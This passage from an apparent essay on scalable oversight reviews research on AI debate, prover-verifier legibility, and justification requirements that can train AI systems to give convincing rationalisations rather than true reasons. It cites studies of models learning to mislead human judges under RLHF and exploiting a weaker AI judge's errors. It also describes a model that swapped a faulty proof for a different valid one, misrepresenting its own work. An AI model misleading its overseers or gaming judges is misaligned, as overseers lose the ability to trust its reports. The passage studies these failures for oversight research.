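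The experiment therefore gives some evidence that the best human players can learn some ideas from inside a superhuman system without anyone explaining them. Understanding an idea also includes noticing when it fails, which the experiment could not test because it counted AlphaZero's move as correct every time. The county engineer would need that ability most, and she may not be as skilled with bridges as those players are at chess.

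### Professional Go players after 2016

Professional players of the board game Go learned from AI without anyone choosing easy concepts for them. In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the former world champion Lee Sedol, and developers released other superhuman programs over the following year. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) examined more than 5.8 million professional moves from 1950 to 2021, using only the first sixty moves of each game.

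They measured the quality of a move with KataGo, a superhuman Go program. If KataGo gave its top move a 55 per cent chance of winning and the player's move 52 per cent, the player's move scored 100 − (55 − 52) = 97. To measure novelty, they found the first move that made a game differ from every earlier game in their records, and subtracted its number from 60. A game that became new at move 10 scored 50, and one that became new later scored lower.

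The quality of play had changed little in 66 years, then rose sharply after superhuman programs arrived. Players also began departing from known play earlier in the game. After adjusting for differences between players and between stages of the game, familiar moves improved by about 0.60 percentage points and novel moves by about 1.11. Novel moves had been 0.61 points worse than familiar ones. This gap shrank to 0.09, but novel moves were still no better on average.

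Perhaps the professionals simply memorised the programs' moves. Shin and colleagues checked this in five ways:

- They removed the roughly 40 per cent of moves that matched KataGo's first choice. The quality of the other moves had still risen.
- They looked at later moves. By move 21, 99 per cent of games had reached a sequence nobody had played before, yet quality also improved between moves 21 and 50.
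- They looked at replies to an opponent who had just departed from KataGo's preferred sequence. These had improved too.
- They counted only novel moves that differed from KataGo's choice, and still found that games became new earlier.
- They added 600,000 computer-generated moves to the records, dated just before the superhuman programs arrived, so that copied sequences would no longer count as new. The rise in novelty barely changed.

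These checks make it very unlikely that memorising whole sequences explains all of the improvement, and Shin and colleagues claim no more than that. But players can also copy smaller patterns. A professional who has memorised a good way to play in one corner can use it without knowing why it works, even when the rest of the board is new. A move that differs from KataGo's first choice may also be one that another program recommended.

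Someone who knows the reason for a move should also know when not to play it. Researchers could test whether the professionals had learned reasons by showing them positions that closely resemble ones they had studied but require a different move. The game records cannot replace this test. They also include no comparable professionals who lacked access to AI, but the programs were probably responsible for the change, since it came suddenly after decades of little progress.

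### New words for machine concepts

The chess and Go players did not need names for what they learned, but an overseer has to discuss an AI system's reasons with other people. The 37th move of AlphaGo's second game against Lee astonished experts. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) write in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that the general concept behind the move is still not understood, and they propose inventing words for such concepts.

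They accept that a long description in ordinary language might convey any concept. But people would find it hard to discuss buildings if they had to describe a house every time they mentioned one. A word can also combine with others, as in "houseboat", and a new word reminds people that a machine's concept may differ from theirs. Researchers who found an activation that tracked whether text was positive or negative called it the "sentiment neuron", which may have encouraged people to assume it matched the human idea of sentiment.

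To add a word to a language model, Hewitt and colleagues leave the model unchanged and train only the list of numbers that represents the new word, using pairs of responses in which only one shows the concept. In one experiment, a model called Gemma graded its own responses, and the researchers trained a word to represent what it graded highly. Gemma's grades averaged 3.8 out of 5 when they asked for responses that were extremely "good" in this new sense, and 3.2 when they asked for the opposite. Gemma refused one request for an extremely "not good" tiramisu recipe on safety grounds. This gave the researchers a clue about its standards, since it often gave refusals its lowest grades.

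Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that having a word for a concept doesn't mean that people understand it. In a follow-up paper, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues trained new words for seven simple concepts, such as flattery and short answers, and asked the model Gemma what each one meant. They then replaced the new word in a request with Gemma's explanation to see whether it had the same effect. On average, the new words produced 92 per cent of the intended change in Gemma's responses, and its longer explanations produced 83 per cent.

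An explanation can pass this test without helping people. Gemma's synonym for a word that meant "one sentence long" was "lack". Asking for "a lack answer" sounds like nonsense to a person, but it cut Gemma's average response from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut the median response of Gemini, a larger model, from 37 sentences to 4. The researchers call such words *machine-only synonyms*. Gemma's description of another word, which they had trained on incorrect answers, mentioned incomplete sentences and random characters. A person who relied on that description might not suspect a fluent but wrong answer.

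These tests measure how models respond to words. To find out whether a new word helps people, researchers would need an experiment more like the one with the grandmasters. Some learners would receive the word with its examples, and others would receive only the examples.

### Explanations written by language models

In *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025) tested machine-written explanations on people. They taught people to find a fault in an electrical circuit by choosing the test that divides the possible faults most evenly. If any one of eight parts might be faulty, a test that divides them four and four always leaves four possibilities, while one that divides them one and seven usually leaves seven. The even split provides 1 bit of information, and the uneven one about 0.54 bits on average.

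A learning program worked out the strategy from example circuits and expressed it as computer code. Language models then explained the code in plain English, and other language models graded the explanations. The researchers checked the best-graded ones and found that some made the serious error of ignoring how the parts of the circuit were connected. The experiment used explanations without that error.

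The analysis covered 144 people, who all practised on circuits and saw feedback on their answers. Forty had no other help, 62 also read the machine-written explanations, and 42 read short explanations written by experts. Everyone then solved fifteen problems for which the same strategy works: five about circuits, five about blocked water pipes and five about finding a number in an ordered list.

The researchers' planned analyses found no significant difference between the groups on any kind of problem, including between readers of the expert-written explanations and readers of the machine-written ones. The researchers then looked at the 56 people who had done best on their first problem. Among them, readers of the expert-written explanations did better on circuits than both other groups, while readers of the machine-written ones did no better than people who had only practised. This is weaker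 evidence, because the researchers chose this comparison after the planned ones had found no significant difference.

People can easily state and use this strategy, so the experiment does not suggest that it was beyond human understanding. The explanations came from DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the models of late 2026 may write better ones. But high grades from a language model are poor evidence that an explanation will teach people anything. The graders also rated machine-written explanations of a game and a sorting method above handmade ones that had helped people in earlier experiments.

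Ai and colleagues suspect that the machine-written explanations were too long for such a simple task. In earlier experiments, some of the same researchers had found that an explanation can do harm if absorbing it takes more mental effort than solving the problem unaided. They measured an explanation's effect as the average score of people who received it minus the average score of people who learned without it, so a negative result meant that the explanation had lowered scores.

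This finding gives some hope for explaining superhuman insights. If an engineer could never have found the flaw in her bridge on her own, even a long explanation might be worth her effort. But she has only a month, and an AI system that explains everything at the same length would waste her time on the parts she could easily work out herself.

### Modelling the learner

To decide what to leave out, an AI teacher needs some idea of what its student knows and how she learns. Ai and colleagues suggest a statistical model that predicts which strategies people will pick up on their own and which they will apply to new problems after an explanation. A teacher could use these predictions to choose an explanation before anyone reads it.

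Predictions about what people will learn would have to come from evidence about people. In the circuit experiment, the language-model graders were a poor guide to what people would learn. The student network in the chess experiment was a somewhat better guide, since grandmasters improved on most of the concepts it had learned. Schut and colleagues caution that concepts a network can learn may still be hard to teach to humans. The network could go over its training positions fifty times, while a grandmaster studied four positions for each concept.

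Letting students ask questions can also show an AI teacher what they have misunderstood. Schut and colleagues suggest that grandmasters could try their own moves against AlphaZero while studying and see how it replies. The player who rejected the pawn advance thought a rook move countered it. If that player had been able to try similar defences during the study phase, AlphaZero's replies might have shown why they failed.

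## Experiments in which weaker judges assess stronger systems' arguments

A chess player who doubts one of AlphaZero's moves can test it only against defences the player thinks of. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed having a second copy of the AI system raise the objections. In Go, for example, a novice cannot tell whether a superhuman program has found a good move, but if two copies of the program play on from that move, the novice can count the score at the end and see which side won. They hoped that a judge could pick out the right answer when two systems argue over it, even if the judge could never have found it alone.

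### How debate works

In a *debate*, two AI systems answer the same question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which gave more true and useful information. One system wins only if the other loses, so each gains by exposing the other's mistakes. This method depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie.

Suppose the question is how many prime numbers there are up to 1,000. The correct answer is 168, but one system, Alice, answers 169. The other system, Bob, disputes this, so Alice has to give the number of primes in each half of the range. Alice gives 95 up to 500 and 74 above it. Bob challenges the second figure, which should be 73. Alice then divides that half in two, and so on. After about ten divisions, Alice is left claiming that a single number, say 871, is prime. The judge divides 871 by 13, gets exactly 67, and rejects Alice's answer.

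The judge only had to check that Alice's figures added up and test one number. If Alice had given the right total, Bob could not have won. A range a thousand times as long would have to be halved only about ten more times. Irving and colleagues prove that with perfect debaters, a judge limited to quick calculations could settle any question that a computer could answer with a moderate amount of memory, even if the computer would take an astronomically long time.

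But the judge of the prime-number debate learns nothing about why there are 168 primes. A talk on this research, *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, describes the more ambitious hope that the human will fully understand why an answer is correct. Debate does not require that. Two systems might argue about the county's bridge until they disagreed only about the thickness of one hanger, which the engineer could send someone to measure. She would then know which system was right about the hanger, but would have to accept the rest of the argument because the opposing system had not challenged it.

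Irving and colleagues also consider a debate about a proof that runs to thousands of pages, in a field the judge has never studied. The debating systems could narrow their dispute to one inference, which the judge might check by its logical form without knowing what the terms mean. Irving and colleagues do not claim to know whether people could do this reliably. They acknowledge that sophisticated arguments may depend on concepts that the judge cannot understand and that nobody can reduce to mechanical rules. A debater would then have to convince the judge that this kind of reasoning was sound, which might be impossible.

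Debate was designed mainly for training AI systems. Once a system has learned to give answers that survive debate, it can state its answer without debating it. A county engineer might therefore receive advice from a system trained by debate and never see an argument for that advice.

### Flaws that nobody can locate

Real debaters have limited time and computing power, so they can miss flaws in an opponent's argument that a perfect debater would find. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on debates between people about physics questions. They found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that the other side had no practical way to find. They called this the *obfuscated arguments problem*.

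Suppose Alice supports a false answer with 1,000 plausible steps, one of which is wrong. If Bob knows which one, he challenges it, the judge checks it and Bob wins. If he knows only that there is a flaw somewhere, he has a one in a thousand chance of finding it with a single challenge. Repeatedly halving the argument does not help, because he would have to guess correctly which half contained the flaw about ten times in a row. Even if he could challenge a hundred different steps, he would miss the flaw nine times in ten.

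The judge cannot rely on Bob's claim that Alice's argument has a flaw he can't find, because a dishonest Bob could say the same of a sound argument. In both cases, the judge would see a long argument in which every step anyone checked was correct.

Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two primes nobody has found. Alice could claim that it has no prime factors below some number X and none above it. Bob can run a quick test that proves the number has factors without revealing them, so he doesn't know which half of Alice's claim is false. A judge might learn to distrust this argument because factoring is known to be hard, but judges had no similar reason to distrust the physics arguments.

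Alice can build an argument like this without knowing where its flaw is. She picks a supporting claim that is probably true if her answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if her answer is wrong. After she does this many times, a false answer will probably rest on several false claims, which make it easy to defend.

Barnes and Christiano conclude that people can trust an argument only if checking random steps would probably expose it when it is wrong. An argument could meet this standard by being short, or by being robust enough to fail only if many steps were wrong. For example, if a 1,000-step argument's conclusion held unless at least 100 steps were false, checking 22 at random would have about a 90 per cent chance of finding a false step whenever the conclusion failed. They believe many important decisions have no supporting argument that is short or robust enough.

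They also give a reason why some insights may be hard to distil. Experts are often justified in being 90 per cent confident of an answer even when they could not write out an argument that a layperson could check step by step in a reasonable time. The experts rely on concepts they trust from long experience. An argument without those concepts may be far longer, and even the experts may be unable to find a mistake in it.

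### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changed the rules so that Bob no longer has to find the flaw. Alice, the *prover*, still divides her argument into parts. Bob, the *estimator*, says how likely each part is to be true. Alice then chooses one part and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low. They repeat the process on that part until they reach a step that the judge can check. Alice gains only if she is right about the direction of Bob's error, and gains more if the error is large.

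Suppose Alice divides the flawed 1,000-step argument into ten parts, and neither system can tell which part contains the flaw. Bob says that exactly one part is false and that each has a 90 per cent chance of being true. Alice's argument requires all ten to be true, so Bob's estimates imply that it fails. If she challenges his estimate for one part, that part will probably be true, but his estimate will have been only 10 percentage points too low. If she then divides that part into ten, he can give each piece a 99 per cent chance of being true and be wrong by only one point, so Alice gains very little from hiding the flaw.

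The rules must also let an honest Alice win, which requires stronger assumptions. She must be able to answer every question her argument raises, and the argument must be *stable*, which means that small changes in the probabilities of its parts have only a small effect on the conclusion. If two thirds of published studies find that a drug works, the claim that most studies support it does not depend on any one of them. A proof with 1,000 essential steps is unstable because an error in any step invalidates it.

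The system may find only unstable arguments for some true answers, and prover-estimator debate rejects those answers along with the false ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that future systems might prove mathematical claims in Lean and use debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence. In the engineer's case, the system might use Lean for the load calculations and debate for the evidence of corrosion.

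They guarantee that Alice will answer nearly all questions correctly if training succeeds under these rules, but the judge may still be unable to tell who is right in a particular debate. Bob also needs more computing power than Alice, and the amount rises steeply with the number of parts at each stage. Three researchers who later joined the project found and fixed an error in the main theorem of an earlier draft, and the July 2026 version includes their correction.

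### Judges who could not see the evidence

Researchers can measure a judge's accuracy only on questions whose answers they already know. In 2018 they also lacked systems that could out-argue people, so Irving and colleagues suggested replacing "thinks better" with "knows more" by giving the debaters information hidden from the judge.

"AI Safety via Debate" (2018) tested debate on pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was a small neural network that saw only six pixels of each picture. It identified 59.4 per cent of the digits when the pixels were chosen at random. In the debates, two programs that could see the whole picture took turns revealing pixels, one arguing for the right digit and the other for a wrong one. The honest program won 88.9 per cent of the time if its opponent had to name a digit in advance, and 74.4 per cent if the opponent could change its answer.

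In a later experiment, Khan and colleagues (2024) had language models debate questions about a passage that the models could read but the judge could not. Judges were more accurate with debate than with *consultancy*, the usual comparison, in which a single system argues for one answer that may be wrong. However, according to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), the advantage shrinks when the judge can read the passage too. This suggests that the debaters helped partly by finding and passing on relevant evidence.

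Kenton and colleagues (2024) used weaker models to judge stronger ones on tasks such as mathematics, coding and logic. When the judge could see everything the debaters could, debate did not consistently beat having the judge answer the question directly.

In experiments with hidden passages, the judge could have answered the question by reading the passage. The county engineer already has the sensor readings and maintenance files. These experiments therefore provide little evidence about whether debate would help her follow reasoning that is too difficult for her.

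### People judging unfamiliar claims

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked 507 people about scientific and technological developments that few non-specialists know well, such as mirror life and the history of supersonic aircraft. The researchers withheld no information from these judges. Each judge chose between two claims, read a debate or questioned a consultant, and chose again. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of the debates and acted as the consultant.

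| What people did | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---:|---:|
| Questioned one consultant | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Read a debate and judged the same claims | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Read a debate and judged different claims on the same topic | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Read a debate and voted, with votes weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The improvements in the second and fourth rows are statistically significant, but guessing would have scored about 50 per cent. The researchers recruited people so that about half began with a false belief about the topic. Reading a debate corrected some mistakes, but people who read one were still wrong more than 40 per cent of the time.

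The third row is the closest to a test of understanding, because people who understand why a claim is true should do better on related claims. Carro and colleagues say the benefit of debate carried over to these claims, but the result was not statistically distinguishable from guessing.

Judges' confidence was somewhat informative about their accuracy. Across the debate experiments, 61.3 per cent of people's judgments were correct, rising to 75 per cent among the roughly one quarter made with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100. An overseer who acted only when a debate left her very confident would still be wrong about a quarter of the time if she were no better than these judges.

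AI judges responded less predictably. After debate, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, but the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small model, fell from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people with mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 judged factual claims more accurately after debates than after consultancy, which tended to make them more confident whether or not they were right. However, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) found in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* that manipulative styles of argument shifted people's verdicts towards whichever side used them.

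The people in these studies lacked knowledge that specialists already had. They might have looked up the answers or learned the subject. Researchers cannot score a debate about an insight that no human can check in any other way, because they would not know which verdict was right.

### Judges who were worse at the task

Elasky and colleagues came closer to testing a difference in ability. They used programming problems and ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles that involve working out a rule from examples of coloured grids and applying it to a new grid. A strong model proposed a solution, and a second copy of it agreed or disagreed and gave reasons. A weaker model, which could see the whole problem, then judged whether the solution was correct.

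In one pairing, the stronger model solved 62.5 per cent of the puzzles by itself and the judge solved 12.5 per cent. Adding the critic raised the judge's score by 14 points compared with consultancy, which has no critic, on a scale that weights recognising right and wrong solutions equally. The judge could therefore use good criticism of a solution even though it could rarely solve a puzzle itself. Debate helped in three of the five pairings, mainly because judges approved fewer wrong solutions.

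The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and when the judge checked its claims. In the two pairings where debate failed, judges checked much less once a critic joined, and treated its disagreement itself as evidence. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule. The tasks also made checking unusually easy, because a critic could point to an example grid that the proposed rule got wrong, or to an input that made a program fail. A critic of the bridge advice may have no comparable evidence to show the engineer.

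Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference, so a single critique gave most of the benefit. The gains therefore did not depend on narrowing a dispute over many rounds, the process that makes debate powerful in theory.

### Wider gaps and longer training

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels (2025) modelled how the chance of successful oversight falls as the gap between overseer and system grows. Engels measured the gap in Elo points, the chess rating scale, on which a player rated 400 points above an opponent is expected to score about 91 per cent. Engels also assumed *nested* oversight, in which each system that passes inspection helps to oversee a stronger one.

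With an overall gap of 400 points, the estimated chance of success was 51.7 per cent for debate and between 9.4 and 13.5 per cent for three other tests, including one on code with back doors. All four estimates fell further for stronger systems. The estimates combine experimental results with a theoretical model, so they do not directly measure how well people could oversee a superhuman system. But they suggest that success against a slightly stronger system is poor evidence of success against a much stronger one.

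A judge's verdicts can also become less reliable as a system trains on them. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model on competition-style mathematics problems, rewarding it when a weaker model judged its answer correct. The judge could solve about 67 per cent of the problems itself. The trained model's accuracy peaked at 72.6 per cent without a critic and 74.7 per cent with one. It reached 77.3 per cent when the researchers rewarded it using the known answers.

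The critic closed nearly half of the gap between using the judge and using the known answers. Without the critic, the model later learned to exploit the judge's errors, and its accuracy fell. The critic kept accuracy near its peak for much longer.

The researchers limited critiques to 150 words because, in early trials without a limit, the judge favoured length, so the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time. The limit worked, but they acknowledge that it also prevents the critic from giving fuller explanations that might help the judge. That could matter more for insights that take many pages to explain.

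### Training systems to write checkable solutions

Debate adds an opponent to help the judge find mistakes. Researchers have also tried to improve the *legibility* of solutions, meaning how easily a reader of a given skill can follow and check them. In *prover-verifier* training, a prover model learns to write solutions that a weaker verifier model can assess. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner et al., 2024) used this method on grade-school mathematics and made the prover's solutions easier to check.

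They also found that training a model to make its solutions checkable reduced its accuracy. Later researchers call this loss a *legibility tax*. The tax is surprising in grade-school mathematics, since people can easily explain how to solve such problems. It may therefore come from the training method, and doesn't necessarily mean that good solutions are hard to explain.

*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) supports that interpretation. Its researchers trained one model, the solver, only to get the right answer, and a second, the translator, to turn the solver's work into a form that a weaker verifier could check. They report stable training without a legibility tax. This approach resembles Carter's proposal for separate systems dedicated to explanation, and it suggests that people may be able to check a system's work even if they can't follow its original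 reasoning.

They also prove that, in the ideal outcome of their training game, the translator is both checkable and faithful to the solution. Faithfulness matters because a translator trained only to pass the check could replace a faulty solution with a different, valid one, as GPT-6 Astra did when it put a faulty school-level proof into Lean. The translator can succeed only if the solution has a checkable version short enough for the verifier to read. Grade-school solutions have such a version, but the expert judgments that Barnes and Christiano describe may not.

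## How requiring justifications can reward persuasion over truth

A *justification requirement* is a rule that people may use an AI system's output only if the system gives reasons that an overseer accepts. The rule works well when the system's real reasons can be explained in a way the overseer can follow. But she can observe only whether an explanation convinces her, not whether it is true, so a system trained on her decisions will learn to convince her.

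### Withhold, admit or rationalise

Suppose the county adopts such a rule, and the advice to close the bridge rests on millions of small interactions that no short account captures. The system could withhold the advice, which leaves the bridge open. It could give the advice and admit that it can't explain why, but the rule would then require the engineer to reject it. Or it could offer a rationalisation that engineers would readily believe, such as corroded hangers.

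Only the rationalisation persuades the overseers to close the bridge, so a developer who measures success by how often overseers adopt the system's advice will unintentionally favour rationalisations.

An example with invented numbers shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose a true account of such advice is long and full of qualifications, and convinces engineers 30 per cent of the time, while an account tailored to what they expect convinces them 85 per cent of the time. The developer collects the accounts that engineers accepted and trains the system to write more like them. At first, 100 of every 1,000 accounts are tailored. Engineers accept 85 of those and 270 of the 900 true ones, so tailored accounts make up 24 per cent of the training examples. If the system reproduces the mixture it trains on, each round multiplies the ratio of tailored to true accounts by 85/30, or about 2.8. After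 five rounds, 95 per cent of the accounts are tailored, even if the system has no intention to deceive.

The engineer also loses information. Suppose true accounts convince her 30 per cent of the time when the advice is right but only 5 per cent when it is wrong, because a true account of bad reasoning often reveals the flaw. If the system is right 90 per cent of the time, the advice she accepts after reading true accounts is right 98 per cent of the time. If tailored accounts convince her equally often whether the advice is right or wrong, the figure stays at 90 per cent, and she could judge the advice just as well from the system's record alone.

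Now suppose an auditor exposes a fraction q of tailored accounts before the engineer decides. The system earns 1 point for an accepted account and nothing for a rejected one, and loses L points for an exposed one. A tailored account then earns on average

0.85(1 − q) − Lq,

while a true account still earns 0.30. If exposure costs the system only the acceptance, so that L = 0, the auditor must catch about 65 per cent of tailored accounts before true ones pay better. If L = 4, catching 12 per cent is enough.

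Heavy penalties can backfire because auditors also make mistakes. Suppose L = 4 and the auditor catches 20 per cent of tailored accounts but also condemns 10 per cent of true ones. Tailored accounts now earn −0.12 and true ones −0.13. Withholding the advice earns zero, so training would favour withholding it. Auditors may also misjudge true accounts most often when the reasoning is unfamiliar, as it will be for many insights.

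The auditor's catch rate may also fall during training. If the auditor catches some styles of rationalisation half the time and another only 2 per cent of the time, the hard-to-catch style earns 0.75 points and will soon become the most common. Debate and prover-verifier training are meant to make false accounts easier to catch or true ones easier to check.

The county could instead reward the system for admitting that it can't explain its advice, perhaps with 0.4 points, and inspect the bridge when advice is unexplained. But an admission would then earn more than a true explanation, so the system might learn to say it can't explain its advice even when it can.

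### Inaccessible information

In *Introduction to inaccessible information*, Paul Christiano, who helped invent debate as a way to oversee AI, argues that it may also be simpler for a system to learn to convince people than to report the information it has. Inaccessible information is, roughly, any information a model has that outsiders cannot reliably get from it.

*Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information* imagines a world that has machine learning but not Newton's mechanics. People train a model on a few hundred days of observations, and it accurately predicts the planets' positions many days later. They can check those predictions against the sky. But if they also train the model to explain why the planets move, they can reward only the explanations that seem right to them, and they may believe that crystal spheres carry the planets.

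The model could learn to translate the information in its internal states into human concepts, which requires some extra machinery. Or it could learn what *Introduction to inaccessible information* calls the *instrumental policy*, which is to give whatever explanation people will find most convincing. A powerful model can already make predictions, so this policy requires little more than an instruction to predict what will convince people. If training favours policies with short descriptions, it may produce the instrumental policy.

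Training may also produce a false justification if it sounds more plausible than the truth. In the essay's example, a model predicts that Bob will refuse ice cream, relying on the fact that he refuses it every third day. That reason sounds absurd, whereas the false explanation "Bob refuses ice cream on cold days, and today is cold" sounds sensible.

The essay also considers what happens when people lack the necessary concept. Suppose Alice is coughing because of exotic nanobots unknown to human medicine. If a model gives the answer a person would give, that answer might be only that Alice is ill, which is true but leaves her doctor unaware that the usual diagnosis will fail.

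One objection is that nobody has shown that the instrumental policy is simpler in real systems. Language models learn from vast amounts of human writing before anyone trains them to explain their conclusions, so they may already have much of what they need for translation. This objection is good for subjects people have written about, but weaker for superhuman insights, because the relevant concepts may not appear in any human text.

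A short policy can also take more computation to carry out. A system following the instrumental policy has to predict how its listener will react to various answers, while an honest system can report what it has already worked out. Training that penalised unnecessary computation might therefore favour honesty, but only if people approved of honest answers about as often as tailored ones.

Christiano has proposed that trainers judge between two answers only when they are confident which is better, so that they don't penalise honest answers for sounding odd. Trainers could also use a more elaborate procedure to label questions that people tend to get wrong. These measures would reduce the pressure to be convincing, but they would not directly reward the truth where nobody can recognise it.

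Finally, some inaccessible information may not matter. Christiano argues that people may not need to understand the nanobots if they can recognise the harm they cause, because a well-designed system could prevent that harm. However, although the engineer can recognise a collapsed bridge, she has to make her decision before she can see whether the bridge collapses.

### Training on human approval

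*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) trains a model to produce outputs that people rate highly. Usually a second model learns to imitate the human ratings and supplies most of the rewards. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this training makes wrong answers more convincing.

They trained one small model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. They rewarded the programming model automatically, using simple tests instead of a model of human ratings. Thirty-five people judged the answers, with up to three minutes for each. Ten students judged the programs, with up to ten minutes for each, and could run their own tests.

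| Task and source of reward | Judges' error rate before → after training | Wrong outputs judges approved before → after |
|---|---:|---:|
| Questions, ratings of similar arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general chatbot preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Judges approved the trained models' outputs 6 to 14 percentage points more often, although the models were barely more accurate. In the first row, the judges ended up doing worse than chance. One faulty program passed every test its judge wrote but only 26.8 per cent of the full set of tests.

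Wen and colleagues also tried rewarding the models only for correct outputs. Accuracy rose, but human approval rose only slightly or fell. The explanations were generally unconvincing and often left judges unsure. Rewarding correct conclusions therefore avoided much of the pressure to mislead, but it did not teach the models to explain their answers.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the code for these experiments and reported major bugs that made the training unrealistic and easy to exploit. When they corrected one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. The figures in the table therefore don't show what ordinary RLHF does to human judges. Even without the bugs, it would be unsurprising if a model rewarded for passing two simple tests learned to write programs that pass simple tests.

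Chandna and colleagues do not dispute that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. The 2026 experiments by Kenton and colleagues are better evidence that models can respond to such an incentive, because their model learned to exploit its judge's errors when no critic was present. But the judge was another AI model, so the result does not show how easily people would be misled.

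### Persuasion by volume

A system can exploit human judges only if it is persuasive enough. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. In most of the experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with an AI system or a human, and then rated their agreement again.

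The AI systems moved people's ratings 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters did. The debaters, who included four world champions, had chosen the topics and had each spent about eight hours on paid research. Forty-three of them then practised against the AI and studied what it would have said in their earlier conversations. This narrowed the gap to 4.1 points.

The gap disappeared when the researchers made the AI write at human length and speed. Its replies had averaged 294 words and appeared almost instantly, whereas the debaters wrote about 54 words and took a minute and a half. The limits cut the AI's checkable factual claims from about 37 to 12 per conversation. Across the groups of human and AI persuaders, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did.

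Readers could barely tell when these claims were inaccurate. Their sense that a persuader had made things up barely correlated with the share of the persuader's claims that were false (0.05, where 1 is a perfect correlation). Readers' feeling that they had learned a lot was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones. If overseers are similar, the engineer's feeling that she has learned something from an account is poor evidence that it is true.

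But the listeners in the study were members of the public who had agreed to take part in online research, not overseers. Policy proposals also don't have correct answers in the way that questions about a bridge do. Specialist knowledge may offer some protection, since the AI's advantage over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. The researchers had also instructed the AI systems to persuade, so the results show how persuasive the systems can be when told to, but not whether a justification requirement would train them to behave that way.

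Among people who answered a follow-up survey five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This is reassuring for decisions that people can revisit. But the engineer has only a month, so any second thoughts may come after the county has closed the bridge or the bridge has collapsed.

### Explanations that accompany wrong advice

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines *over-reliance* as accepting incorrect AI advice and *under-reliance* as rejecting correct advice. A good explanation should reduce both by helping people tell correct advice from incorrect.

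*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined the results of 27 articles about explanations such as lists of the factors that influenced a prediction. People who received AI advice with explanations outperformed people who had no help by 0.52 standard deviations, enough to take an average person to about the 70th percentile of the unaided group. But adding explanations to AI advice improved performance by only 0.09 standard deviations, enough to take an average person to about the 54th percentile of the group that received advice alone.

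Even that small benefit may be an overestimate. The average benefit was 0.28 in the studies with the most serious risk of bias, but 0.05 in those with a low risk, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. When Haag excluded the high-risk studies, the overall benefit fell to 0.07 and was no longer statistically significant.

These figures measure accuracy, which can hide a rise in over-reliance. Suppose a system gives 100 pieces of advice, of which 80 are right, and people make the correct decision whenever they reject wrong advice. Without explanations, they accept 60 of the right pieces and 10 of the wrong ones, so they make 70 correct decisions. With explanations, they accept 64 of the right pieces and 14 of the wrong ones, and again make 70 correct decisions, but they now accept 70 per cent of the wrong advice instead of 50 per cent. If the wrong advice concerns the most dangerous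 bridges, the four extra mistakes do more harm than the four extra pieces of right advice do good.

A false explanation can also do harm when the advice is right. *Don't be Fooled* (2024) reports an experiment in which some of the 160 participants received correct advice with incorrect explanations. They inferred faulty strategies from the explanations, which impaired their knowledge of how to do the task once they no longer had the AI's help. Similarly, a rationalisation about corroded hangers might lead the engineer to look for corrosion on other bridges and miss the weakness the system had detected.

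Warnings are only a partial remedy. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) tested three ways of discouraging people from relying too much on language models. These interventions reduced over-reliance but generally also made people reject more good advice. A disclaimer about relying on the advice helped people tell when to use it, but only on questions from a law school admission test. People's confidence also tended to rise more when they had made the wrong decision about whether to rely on the model than when they had made the right one.

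These studies mostly concern how people use explanations while making a decision, but explanations may be more useful for learning. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) suggests that they could direct people's attention to the features of a case that matter and show how to use them. Haag left out studies in which people received explanations only after a task to help them with later ones, so the meta-analysis provides little evidence about this benefit. The benefit would depend on the explanations being true, as the experiment with incorrect explanations shows.

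### Reasons composed after the decision

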